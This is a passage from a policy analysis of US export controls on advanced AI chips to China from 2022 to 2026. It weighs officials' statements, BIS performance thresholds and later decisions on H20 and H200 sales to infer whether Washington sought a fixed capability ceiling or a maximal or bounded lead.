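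Sullivan was more ambitious the next day, when he spoke to military officers and other national security professionals at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said American technology companies had given the country a real national security lead, "a lead that we want to extend". That suggests the aim was a maximal lead, but he was talking about the companies and not about export controls. He described the chip controls separately, as limiting competitors' access to the chips needed for "frontier AI systems with national security implications". This description combines a relative term, "frontier", with a concern about use.

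Sullivan also warned the officers that having the best models would not be enough if rivals deployed theirs faster. So in his view, a lead in models was valuable because it could become a lead in military and intelligence capability. The United States could still lose that advantage through slow procurement, a problem export controls would not fix.

He was there to announce President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). The memorandum made it federal policy to "preserve and expand" American advantages in AI by promoting innovation, protecting developers from foreign spies and managing risks. Its measures include easier immigration for skilled workers and quicker permits for data centers and the power plants that supply them. These would increase the American lead by improving American AI, without necessarily making Chinese AI worse.

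Biden also wrote that success would be measured by the "preeminence of United States technology and innovation" and by American leadership in developing global norms. Preeminence is comparative, so this is good evidence of a frontier-relative goal for AI policy as a whole. It is weaker evidence about chip controls, because a government can subsidize its own industry to lead and use export controls for something narrower. BIS made roughly this distinction between the CHIPS Act and its own rule in 2023.

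The memorandum also addresses dangerous capabilities, mostly through testing. Biden told the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. A lead over China could not have replaced these tests, since American models could pose the same risks.

Brainard (2024) wrote in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* that "retaining US leadership in the most advanced AI models" would be vital for national security. Retaining a lead is a weaker aim than expanding one, so her verb allows a bounded lead, while Biden's favors a maximal one. But both statements described the same policy on the same day, so the difference in wording is weak evidence that their aims differed.

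By December 2024 Raimondo doubted that controls could preserve the US lead. In the interview with Ward and Fitch in which she dismissed attempts to hold China back, she also said that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls". *US Commerce Secretary* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes her view that the only way to beat China was to stay ahead by innovating faster. A year earlier she had wanted to keep China from catching up by denying it technology. She still wanted the United States to stay ahead, but she now put more faith in speeding up US innovation than in slowing down China.

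Faster American innovation does not serve a fixed goal in the same way. If China is going to reach a dangerous capability in 2028, it will still reach it then even if American companies double their pace, though they could use the time to develop defenses. Raimondo had helped run the CHIPS Act program and was about to leave office, so she may have been defending her record. Three weeks after the interview appeared, she presented the AI Diffusion Rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI from foreign adversaries, which suggests she had not given up on denial.

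### How BIS answered Sullivan's phrase

Sullivan's speech entered the official record through a public comment on the 2022 rule. The commenter quoted his rejection of the sliding scale and called the rule evidence of a significant shift in policy. The commenter was partly critical, predicting that the United States would struggle to maintain "as large a lead as possible" if it acted alone, alienated its allies and stopped companies from selling consumer technology around the world.

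The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied in October 2023, under a heading about the need to review the controls regularly. It described Sullivan's remarks as an example of the administration "previewing policy and related controls". It wrote that, "consistent with the policy described by" Sullivan, the 2022 controls responded to rapid technological advances that could serve sensitive national security activities and human rights violations. BIS said it needed the controls to address "current national security threats presented by China".

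BIS thus accepted the speech as a preview of its own rule. It could easily have corrected the commenter's account of the policy but did not. But BIS did not itself repeat the phrase "as large of a lead as possible". The reasons it gave were about harmful uses and present threats.

The policy can be reconciled with those reasons, because when chips improve quickly, a rival two generations behind soon has what the leader has today. In the example above this takes four years, and it would take two if new generations arrived every year. An official worried about what China could do with today's best chips would therefore have to abandon the sliding scale, and sooner the faster chips improved. BIS may have had something like this fixed-goal reason for ending the old policy in mind when it cited the speed of advances.

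That reason does not fully support Sullivan's conclusion, though. It supports capping exports at a fixed level, while Sullivan wanted the lead to be as large as possible, with no level at which it would be large enough. BIS's reply does not resolve this difference. BIS also promised to reevaluate the technical limits over time, but did not say whether it might raise them, lower them or both.

### How much weight a speech deserves

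The preambles have some clear advantages over officials' remarks as evidence. Other departments reviewed the rules before BIS issued them, and BIS had to connect its reasons to powers Congress had given it. A speech may reflect one official's emphasis or a speechwriter's choice of phrase. Estevez and Chhabra were answering questions without a script, and the officials also adapted their remarks to their listeners.

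| Speaker and date | Audience | Goal the words support |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Technology policy conference | Maximal lead |
| Chhabra, September 2022 | Public webcast at a think tank | Maximal lead |
| Estevez, October 2022 | Policy analysts and reporters | Maximal lead or fixed-capability |
| Raimondo, October 2023 | Reporters | Mainly fixed-capability |
| Kendler, November 2023 | Companies that had to comply | Fixed-capability and frontier-relative |
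| Raimondo, December 2023 | Defense forum | Mainly frontier-relative |
| Sullivan, 23 October 2024 | Economic policy audience | Frontier-relative, in military terms |
| Sullivan, 24 October 2024 | Military and security professionals | Maximal lead, with some denial |
| Raimondo, December 2024 | Newspaper readers | Frontier-relative |

Raimondo and Sullivan both talked about leads more with defense audiences than with reporters or economists in the same season. But audience doesn't fully explain what officials said, since Sullivan announced the aim of "as large of a lead as possible" at a technology conference, and Kendler mentioned a relative advantage when speaking to exporters.

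These nine statements are not all independent evidence. Chhabra and Estevez were both citing Sullivan when they said the old policy was over, so their remarks mainly confirm that his speech was the administration's position and not a slip. Kendler's sentence adds more because she used different terms and explained the purpose of specific rules.

Sullivan's seniority is the best reason to take his speech seriously. As National Security Advisor, he coordinated policy across the departments that review BIS's rules. Estevez, the head of BIS, told an audience at CNAS that he had "guidance from the top" and mentioned Sullivan's recent public comments on export controls as part of it. Because Estevez treated the speech as guidance, it is hard to dismiss as rhetoric, even though BIS's lawyers left its key phrase out of the rule.

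The lawyers had reasons to leave the goal of a large lead out of the rules. BIS had to justify restrictions on particular products, and weapons and surveillance were more concrete grounds than a general wish to be ahead. It also needed cooperation from allies whose companies would lose sales. Officials are therefore likely to understate the goal in a rule's preamble, though they are also likely to exaggerate it in a speech to a defense forum.

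The preambles are better evidence of why BIS controlled a particular chip or machine, because BIS had to explain each restriction and answer objections to it. But they contain much less about what should happen to the limits as American chips improve, so the officials' remarks deserve more weight on that question. Sullivan addressed it directly when he ended the sliding scale, as did Estevez when he promised to keep his floor where it was. In these remarks, officials consistently rejected the aim of a limited lead over China.

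## What the chip thresholds imply about the goal

Alan Estevez said in October 2022 that the limit on chips would stay where it was. The exact thresholds in the rules show that BIS kept its main limit steady through 2024, while the best American chips became several times more powerful. It is harder to tell from the thresholds why BIS did so.

### The limits of October 2022

In its first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted a chip only if it met two conditions, one of which was a performance score of at least 4,800. This score, an early version of total processing performance (TPP), multiplied a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score.

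The other condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Developers divide the training of a large model among many chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another. If the links are slow, the chips spend part of their time waiting. Because BIS required both conditions, a chip with links below that speed was not controlled, however high its score was.

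BIS also set a limit for whole machines. The supercomputer definition described earlier covers machines that reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 10 feet high and 65 feet square. Exporters needed a license to send many kinds of items to such a machine in China, including chips well below the 4,800 limit. One commenter complained that this requirement could stop the shipment of an ordinary laptop.

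The supercomputer definition fits BIS's concern with weapons design. Scientists simulating an explosion or a missile in flight usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. The chip score fits BIS's concern with AI, since AI training works well with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

BIS did not derive either limit from a particular weapon or AI system. In the 2022 preamble, it mentioned the "data volumes and computational loads" needed to model nuclear explosions, but gave no figures. The two Chinese supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear explosive work, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, originally had theoretical peaks of about 5 and 55 petaflops. Both were below the 100-petaflop limit, so that limit can't be the point at which a computer becomes useful for nuclear weapons.

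The chip limits closely match Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020 and became the standard chip for training large models. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. In 2023 BIS also told chip factories to treat an order from a Chinese company as a warning sign if it was for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The A100 has about 54 billion. BIS did not say that it had based its limits on the A100, but three figures so close to one chip's are unlikely to be a coincidence.

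The match between the 2022 threshold and the A100 does not establish the goal of the controls. Officials may have chosen the A100 because it was among the most advanced chips, or because developers had shown that it could train models with military value. The first reason implies a limit relative to the best chips available and the second a limit at a fixed level of capability, but both could have led to the same threshold in 2022.

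### The test BIS adopted in 2023

Commenters on the first rule complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the old score with TPP, which it defined more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The exporter adds up the result for all the processing units on the chip and uses whichever bit length gives the highest total. Advertised speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip can skip zeros, do not count. For the A100, the calculation is 2 × 156 × 16, which again gives 4,992.

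BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The area includes only processing circuits made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in modern advanced chips, so a designer cannot lower the density by attaching cheap silicon made with an older process.

| Treatment of data center chips | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
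| License required | 4,800 or more | Any |
| License required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip needs to match only one row. In the notification tier, an exporter had to tell BIS before shipping the chip to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. The exporter could not use this route to supply a military buyer.

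BIS was more lenient with chips not designed or marketed for data centers. They needed no license under this control if their TPP was below 4,800, and could go through the notification process if it was higher. A powerful gaming chip could therefore reach China more easily than a data center chip with the same TPP. BIS was trying to identify chips that developers would use to train large models, and this difference in treatment makes it hard to read 4,800 as the point at which any chip becomes dangerous.

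### Why BIS changed the measures

In its 2023 press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had removed the limit on link speed because of public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of the first rule's effects. The preamble gives the more specific finding that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training. Slower links had evidently cost developers less than BIS expected. (In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was retaining the link-speed limit, but the new control contains no such limit. The reply was probably left over from an earlier draft.)

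The density measure stops buyers from getting around the TPP threshold by combining smaller chips. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimeters, so its density is 5.92. A designer could divide it into three chips, each with a TPP of 1,600 and an area of about 270 square millimeters. None would reach 4,800, but a buyer could combine all three to get the original computing power. Each chip would still have a density of 5.92, so each would need a license under the 2023 rule.

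The method would not cover the same chip divided into four, because each smaller chip would have a TPP of 1,200 and fall outside both tiers. BIS may have thought that connecting so many small chips would be too inefficient to matter, but it did not explain why it set the lowest TPP threshold at 1,600.

The example's area of 811 square millimeters is close to the A100's 826, so the density limit looks like the old performance limit restated for a chip of about that size. The other two TPP figures, 2,400 and 1,600, are exactly a half and a third of 4,800. BIS probably based the new test on the number it already had, rather than on a new estimate of how much computing power a dangerous model would require.

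### Four Nvidia chips under both tests

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications for the first three chips and reported specifications for the H20. The H100 figures are for the version with the fastest links.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,830 | 2,368 |
| Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
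| Area (square millimeters) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 2022 test | License | No license | License | No license |
| 2023 test | License | License | License | No license or notification |

The A800 was an A100 with slower links. Its score was above 4,800, but its link speed was below 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it to China under the 2022 rule. When BIS dropped the link condition, the A800's score alone was enough to require a license, even without the new density measure.

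Nvidia made a similar version of the H100, called the H800, with the same 400-gigabyte links. The 2022 rule did not restrict chips for processing speed alone, so Chinese companies could legally buy a chip with more than three times the rule's threshold score from March 2023, when Nvidia disclosed the H800, until BIS revised the rule that October.

With the H20, Nvidia did the reverse, keeping the fast links and cutting the processing speed. The chip's TPP of 2,368 is about half the main license limit and only 32 points below 2,400, where the first notification row begins. It also narrowly misses the second row, which starts at a lower TPP but requires a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is 2.9 because it has about the same area as the H100 but does far less processing.

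BIS's test also left out memory bandwidth. The H20 can reportedly read its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, faster than the standard H100's 3.35. Bandwidth matters more for running a finished model than for training one, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly as the model generates an answer. An H20 is therefore a much better substitute for an H100 in a chatbot service than one would expect from its TPP. If BIS feared that a Chinese commander would use a model to plan operations, the ability to run models mattered too, but TPP and density mainly limited the ability to train them.

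### Why the memory limit did not settle the H20's status

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a limit on high-bandwidth memory, the kind that gives the H20 its advantage. The limit was based on "memory bandwidth density", the speed at which a stack of memory transfers data divided by the stack's area. BIS controlled stacks above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A stack that covers 110 square millimeters and transfers 800 gigabytes a second has a density of about 7.3, far above the limit.

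The memory limit applied only to memory shipped separately, so it covered the H20's memory as a component but not the H20 itself, whose total processing performance (TPP) and performance density were still below the 2023 limits.

A license exception for some less advanced memory took the same approach. It let suppliers send memory stacks to a packaging plant to be joined to a processor, but only if the finished chip stayed within the TPP and density limits. BIS also required suppliers to account for the stacks they sent. A supplier that sent 100,000 stacks and could trace only 98,900 to finished chips would have to explain the difference or report it. The H20's status changed only with separate licensing decisions in 2025.

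### How a fixed limit produces a growing lead

The 4,800 limit stays the same from year to year while the best American chips improve. The figures for the last two chips come from conversions in Harithas's analysis of the AI Diffusion Rule.

| Chip | Year announced | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,830 | 3.3 |
| B200 | 2024 | 35,900 | 7.5 |
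| GB300 | 2025 | 59,900 | 12.5 |

The gap grew from 3.3 times to 12.5 times without BIS having to change anything. The gap between the best American chip and the best one Nvidia could sell to China without notifying BIS was even larger. An H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20, and a GB300 has about 25 times.

An unchanged limit, like Estevez's "floor", suits a fixed goal and a maximal lead equally well because the lead grows as American chips improve. If they stopped improving, an official with a fixed goal would leave the limit unchanged, but one who wanted a maximal lead would have to lower it to keep the lead growing.

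An official who wanted a bounded lead would raise the chip thresholds as technology improved. Jake Sullivan had rejected such a sliding scale for advanced chips, but BIS took a similar approach in an older control in the same regulations. BIS has long restricted computers by "adjusted peak performance", which adds together the speeds of a machine's processors, and the limits rose as ordinary computers improved. A commenter on the 2022 rule noted that one limit was about to rise from 29 to 70 units. A related limit, on technology for making computers, rose from 15 units in the text of the 2022 rule to 24 in the text of the 2023 rule.

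This contrast is good evidence that the frozen chip limit was a choice, since BIS and the other departments raised the limit for general computers as the technology improved in the same period. The comparison isn't perfect, because the United States agrees on the older limits with some 40 other countries but imposed the chip limit alone. The older limits may reflect what those countries would accept as well as what the US government wanted.

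A constant chip limit does not keep China's AI capability constant, because training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model every year, BIS would have to cut the limit from 4,800 to 1,200 after two years to keep the same capability out of reach. BIS introduced lower limits in 2023, but justified them as a way to prevent workarounds and did not mention better training methods. Its policy is therefore more consistent with a fixed limit on hardware than with a fixed limit on what China's models can do.

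### Many weaker chips

Total computing power depends on the number of chips as well as the performance of each. In 2023, BIS told a commenter that the new control applied to the performance of a single chip, while the older measure for computers covered several chips together.

Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold that BIS later used in the AI Diffusion Rule, would take 100,000 H100s about 29 days if they ran at 40 percent of their full speed. The same number of H20s would take about 195 days at the same efficiency. To finish in 29 days, a developer would need roughly 670,000 H20s at that efficiency, and probably more in practice, because larger clusters lose more time to communication and breakdowns. The developer would also have to pay for more buildings and electricity.

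A limit on each chip makes a large training run slower and more expensive, but does not rule it out. BIS recognized this when it described the chips in its notification tier as useful for training large systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". China's government and its largest technology companies fit that description. Although BIS later set country caps for most of the world, it never capped how many below-threshold chips China could buy.

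The supercomputer control came closest to a cap on total computing power, because it applied to everything in one machine. Reaching its threshold of 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision takes about 5,100 A100s or about 1,500 H100s. Because the definition is fixed, it covers smaller clusters as chips improve, which helps explain why BIS asked whether commercial data centers would increasingly fall within it.

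The definition could cover chips that otherwise needed no license, such as the H20. At the H20's reported 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations a second, about 4,500 of them would reach 200 petaflops. An exporter who knew that a Chinese buyer planned to put that many into one machine of the specified size would need a license. But the limit applied to each machine separately, so a company could own several smaller clusters without reaching it. A company might also be able to avoid the limit by spreading the same equipment over a larger space. BIS also conceded that exporters could not be expected to collect statements from every computer user in China.

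The absence of a cap on the number of chips suggests that BIS did not have a precise ceiling in mind for Chinese AI. Keeping China below a set amount of training compute would require limiting the number of chips as well as their quality. The absence of a cap also fits poorly with the goal of the largest possible lead, since each extra H20 added to China's total compute. The limits make most sense as a way to raise the cost of training, which would delay China under either goal. They may also reflect a wish to preserve some American sales.

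### What the changes to the limits suggest

In 2023, BIS tightened the rule but kept the performance threshold at 4,800. This fits well with the goal of holding China to a fixed ceiling. It fits almost as well with the goal of keeping the largest possible lead over China, because the A800 and H800 were helping Chinese developers keep up.

The notification tier is harder to reconcile with the goal of a maximal lead. BIS expected it to produce about 3,000 notifications a year, compared with 200 license applications from its other changes to the license requirements. Some of the notifications would have been for gaming chips, but the estimate still suggests that BIS expected a fair amount of trade in chips near the limit and wanted to watch it without stopping all of it. An official seeking the largest possible lead might accept this trade for the sake of Nvidia's revenue, but BIS did not give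 that reason.

BIS also allowed for technical progress in one part of the rule. It expected ordinary consumer chips to improve and did not want to restrict them by accident. It said it had exempted chips outside data centers so that the new lower limits would not "increasingly control" them. But the limit for data center chips stayed the same.

BIS's statement that parameters "over time may need to be reevaluated" is weak evidence about the goal, because it is compatible with raising the limits, as a bounded lead would require, or with lowering them, as either of the other goals might. In the surrounding passage, BIS said its reviews were meant to make the controls "more effective", which slightly suggests closing gaps rather than letting China have better chips.

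The 2024 controls are a better test than the 2023 ones of whether the US sought only a bounded lead. When BIS restricted the A800 in 2023, the A100 design was only one generation behind the H100, so even a policy of staying two generations ahead would have kept it from China. In March 2024 Nvidia announced the B200, which put the A100 two generations behind. Under the old sliding scale, BIS could then have started to allow chips of the A100's class into China. When it revised the controls again in December, it left the 4,800 limit in place. The B200 had barely reached customers by then, so BIS may not yet have had time to raise the limit. But it had also spent that year looking for ways to tighten the controls, and nothing in the December changes suggests that it planned to raise the limit.

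## What later decisions show about the aims

In January 2026, under President Donald Trump, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a way for Chinese companies to buy chips whose performance was more than four times the limit it had kept through 2024. Trump's officials also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and blocked, then allowed, sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

These decisions are weak evidence of what President Biden's officials had wanted, because new officials made them. They are better evidence of how firmly the US government as a whole held the reasons BIS had published, because whether a chip would help China design weapons does not depend on who is president.

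### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it "out of the hands of our adversaries".

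Kessler kept the aim of denying advanced AI to adversaries. His objections were about the harm the rule would do to everyone else, not about China. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting customers use American chips to train or run Chinese models.

BIS also promised a replacement. According to 3DTested, a draft that tied licensing to the size of a planned data center disappeared from the government's regulatory tracking system in 2026, and an official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage. By July 2026 Kessler had changed his mind. He told Congress that he did not think the rule was "worth replacing", though he expected to issue other rules on chips and AI, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

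BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after announcing that it would. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS removed most of the rule but kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips and an exception for chip manufacturing. BIS restored the older license requirements for certain groups of countries. Citing the risk of diversion, it also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted most sales there to companies with American headquarters. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists the country quotas and the control on model weights among the deleted provisions.

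The deletion of the weights control matters most for judging the aims. Its threshold of 10^26 training operations was the closest BIS had come to naming a level at which a model becomes dangerous. Officials who wanted to keep a fixed capability out of China's reach would have had good reason to lower the threshold or look for a better measure instead of dropping it.

### The H20, blocked and then allowed

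In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS had raised this concern, among others, in 2022. The new requirement covered memory bandwidth, which BIS's earlier tests had left out.

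The policy lasted about three months. The administration then assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China.

The H20 had not changed since April, so any danger from building a supercomputer with a thousand of them remained in the summer. Paying 15 percent to the US Treasury would not reduce that danger. Either officials had never given it much weight, or they had decided that something else mattered more.

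Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, the H20. He said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, a separate reason unrelated to the state of Chinese AI.

"Fourth best" is defined relative to Nvidia's other chips, so the chips available to China would improve whenever Nvidia's best ones did. The US would have a limited lead, much like under the sliding scale that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

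An official who wanted to enforce a fixed ceiling would judge the H20 by what it can do, regardless of how it ranks against other chips. An official who wanted the largest possible lead would not normally sell even the fourth-best chip, because each one adds to China's computing power. But under the dependence argument, selling chips could increase the lead by keeping China reliant on US technology.

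### How selling chips might slow a rival

Developers write software for a particular family of chips, so a company that moves from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's has to rewrite and retest much of its code. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei gets less revenue and less help in finding faults, and Washington keeps a supply that it can later cut off. Lutnick hoped to deprive Chinese chip designers of customers, a different aim from that of BIS in December 2024, when it tried to keep Chinese chip plants from getting machines.

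Whether this works depends on timing. Suppose Chinese companies produce chips with 100 units of computing power this year. Without American competition, their output would grow by 60 percent a year. If China imported 100 units a year from the United States, their output would grow by only 30 percent a year.

| Year | New supply without imports | New supply with imports | Total so far without imports | Total so far with imports |
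|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 160 | 230 | 260 | 430 |
| 3 | 256 | 269 | 516 | 699 |
| 4 | 410 | 320 | 926 | 1,019 |
| 5 | 655 | 386 | 1,581 | 1,404 |

The sales leave China with more computing power in total for four years, and less only in the fifth. Two officials who both wanted the largest possible lead could therefore disagree about selling. One who expected the next three years of AI development to be decisive would oppose the sales, while one thinking about the 2030s might support them.

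The example also assumes that imports slow the growth of domestic production. The Chinese government can prevent this by subsidizing local chips or telling companies to buy them, so that imports add to China's total supply. China seems to have done something like this. By January 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said that China was rejecting a better American chip and outfoxing American strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

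### The terms for selling the H200

That better chip was Nvidia's H200, which performs calculations as fast as the H100, far faster than the H20, and has faster memory than either. According to JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the government. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the planned Rubin generation. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

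The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision in a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. BIS evidently chose the limits to fit two existing products, much as the 2022 limits had closely matched the A100.

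Exporters also had to meet a series of conditions.

| Subject | What the exporter must show | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | China and Macau will receive no more than half as much of the product as American customers have | American lead |
| Supply | No American order will be late, and no factory capacity will be diverted from American customers | American lead |
| Use | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons programs | Harmful uses |
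| Remote access | The buyer screens its customers, and BIS receives a list of those in or from China, Russia and six other places | Harmful uses |
| Testing | An independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the chips' performance | Enforcement |

BIS began the preamble with the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and said it wanted to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The policy's main justification is the position of the United States relative to China, and the military and weapons concerns that dominated most of the earlier preambles appear only in the conditions.

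The quantity limit lets exporters send China up to half as many H200s as American customers have bought. If American customers had bought a million, exporters could send up to 500,000 to China, and if American customers then bought another million, the limit would rise to a million. A limit that rises with American purchases is what one would expect from an official who wants a bounded lead.

The limit would not guarantee that the United States had twice China's computing power, because BIS applied it to each product separately and did not count Huawei's chips, smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS also left out the newer chips that only Americans could buy, which would make the real gap larger. The broader standard, that China should "not exceed" the United States, would permit equality if taken literally.

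The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fixed the technical limit at 21,000 and restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The limit will produce a bounded lead only if BIS raises it as American chips improve. Kessler hinted at this in the bureau's January press release, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". He also said that H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", a milder version of Lutnick's argument.

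The rule is hardest to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. In 2022 BIS treated a score of 4,800 as high enough to threaten American security, at least in a chip with fast links, and the H200 scores more than three times that. BIS did not say that this danger had disappeared. It also accepted exporters' assurances about end use and buyers' own screening of their customers. It did not mention military-civil fusion, its earlier reason for suspecting civilian buyers.

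Some of the terms seem to concern money more than China's capabilities. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through American territory first. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that Washington also raised tariffs at that time on imported chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collected its share at import.

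### How many chips China could buy

The Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s by May 2026, but Kessler told Congress in July that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne.

Beijing also restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses arrived in August, after Chinese chips had taken much of the market. China's government required most of the licensed chips to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them. Beijing evidently understood the argument about dependence and did not want its developers to rely on US chips.

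The United States had approved far more chips for China than it had shipped. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records. Companies had requested licenses to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Of these, 879,868 were approved, about 26 percent, but it was unclear how many had arrived (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

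Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips. If these were all H200s, the order was about three times the national quota BIS planned in January 2025 for countries such as India, and Tencent could perform 10^26 operations in about 20 days by running the chips in one cluster at 40 percent of full speed. In January 2025, BIS had set 10^26 operations as its threshold for controlling model weights. A government trying to keep China below that level of computing would not have approved the order.

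But the approval rate does not fit with officials being indifferent either. They had approved about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to sell, though some of the other applications may still have been pending.

Mast's committee emphasized that some approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, so BIS did not ignore the list in those cases. BIS also defines a military end user differently from the Pentagon, and a company on the list may not meet BIS's definition. Even so, BIS's earlier argument about military-civil fusion was about large commercial companies with possible military ties, like these.

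### Objections from Congress and former officials

In July 2025, within weeks of the H20 decision, Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined about 20 former officials and policy experts in a letter to Lutnick opposing it. They called the decision a strategic misstep that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. They also argued that the H20 was not inferior in the way that mattered, because it is very good at running finished models. A chip that ranks fourth for training models may rank higher for running them, so the size of a limited lead depends on which task officials measure.

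Opposition in Congress came from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 to make the government notify Congress before allowing AI chip sales to adversaries, as it does for arms sales. The draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20. Tom's Hardware instead describes the bill as writing into law the existing limits under which companies could sell the H20 without a license. Under either description, the bill would fix a performance level in statute, which would make a sliding scale harder to run.

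The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, even though the White House disliked it (Roll Call, 2026). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) had reported earlier that month that most Republicans avoided criticizing the sales in public, though some were unhappy in private. ArcaMax reports that Sacks endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States favorably against China. He objected over who should control the policy and how much freedom the president needed, but he did not dispute that the United States should stay ahead.

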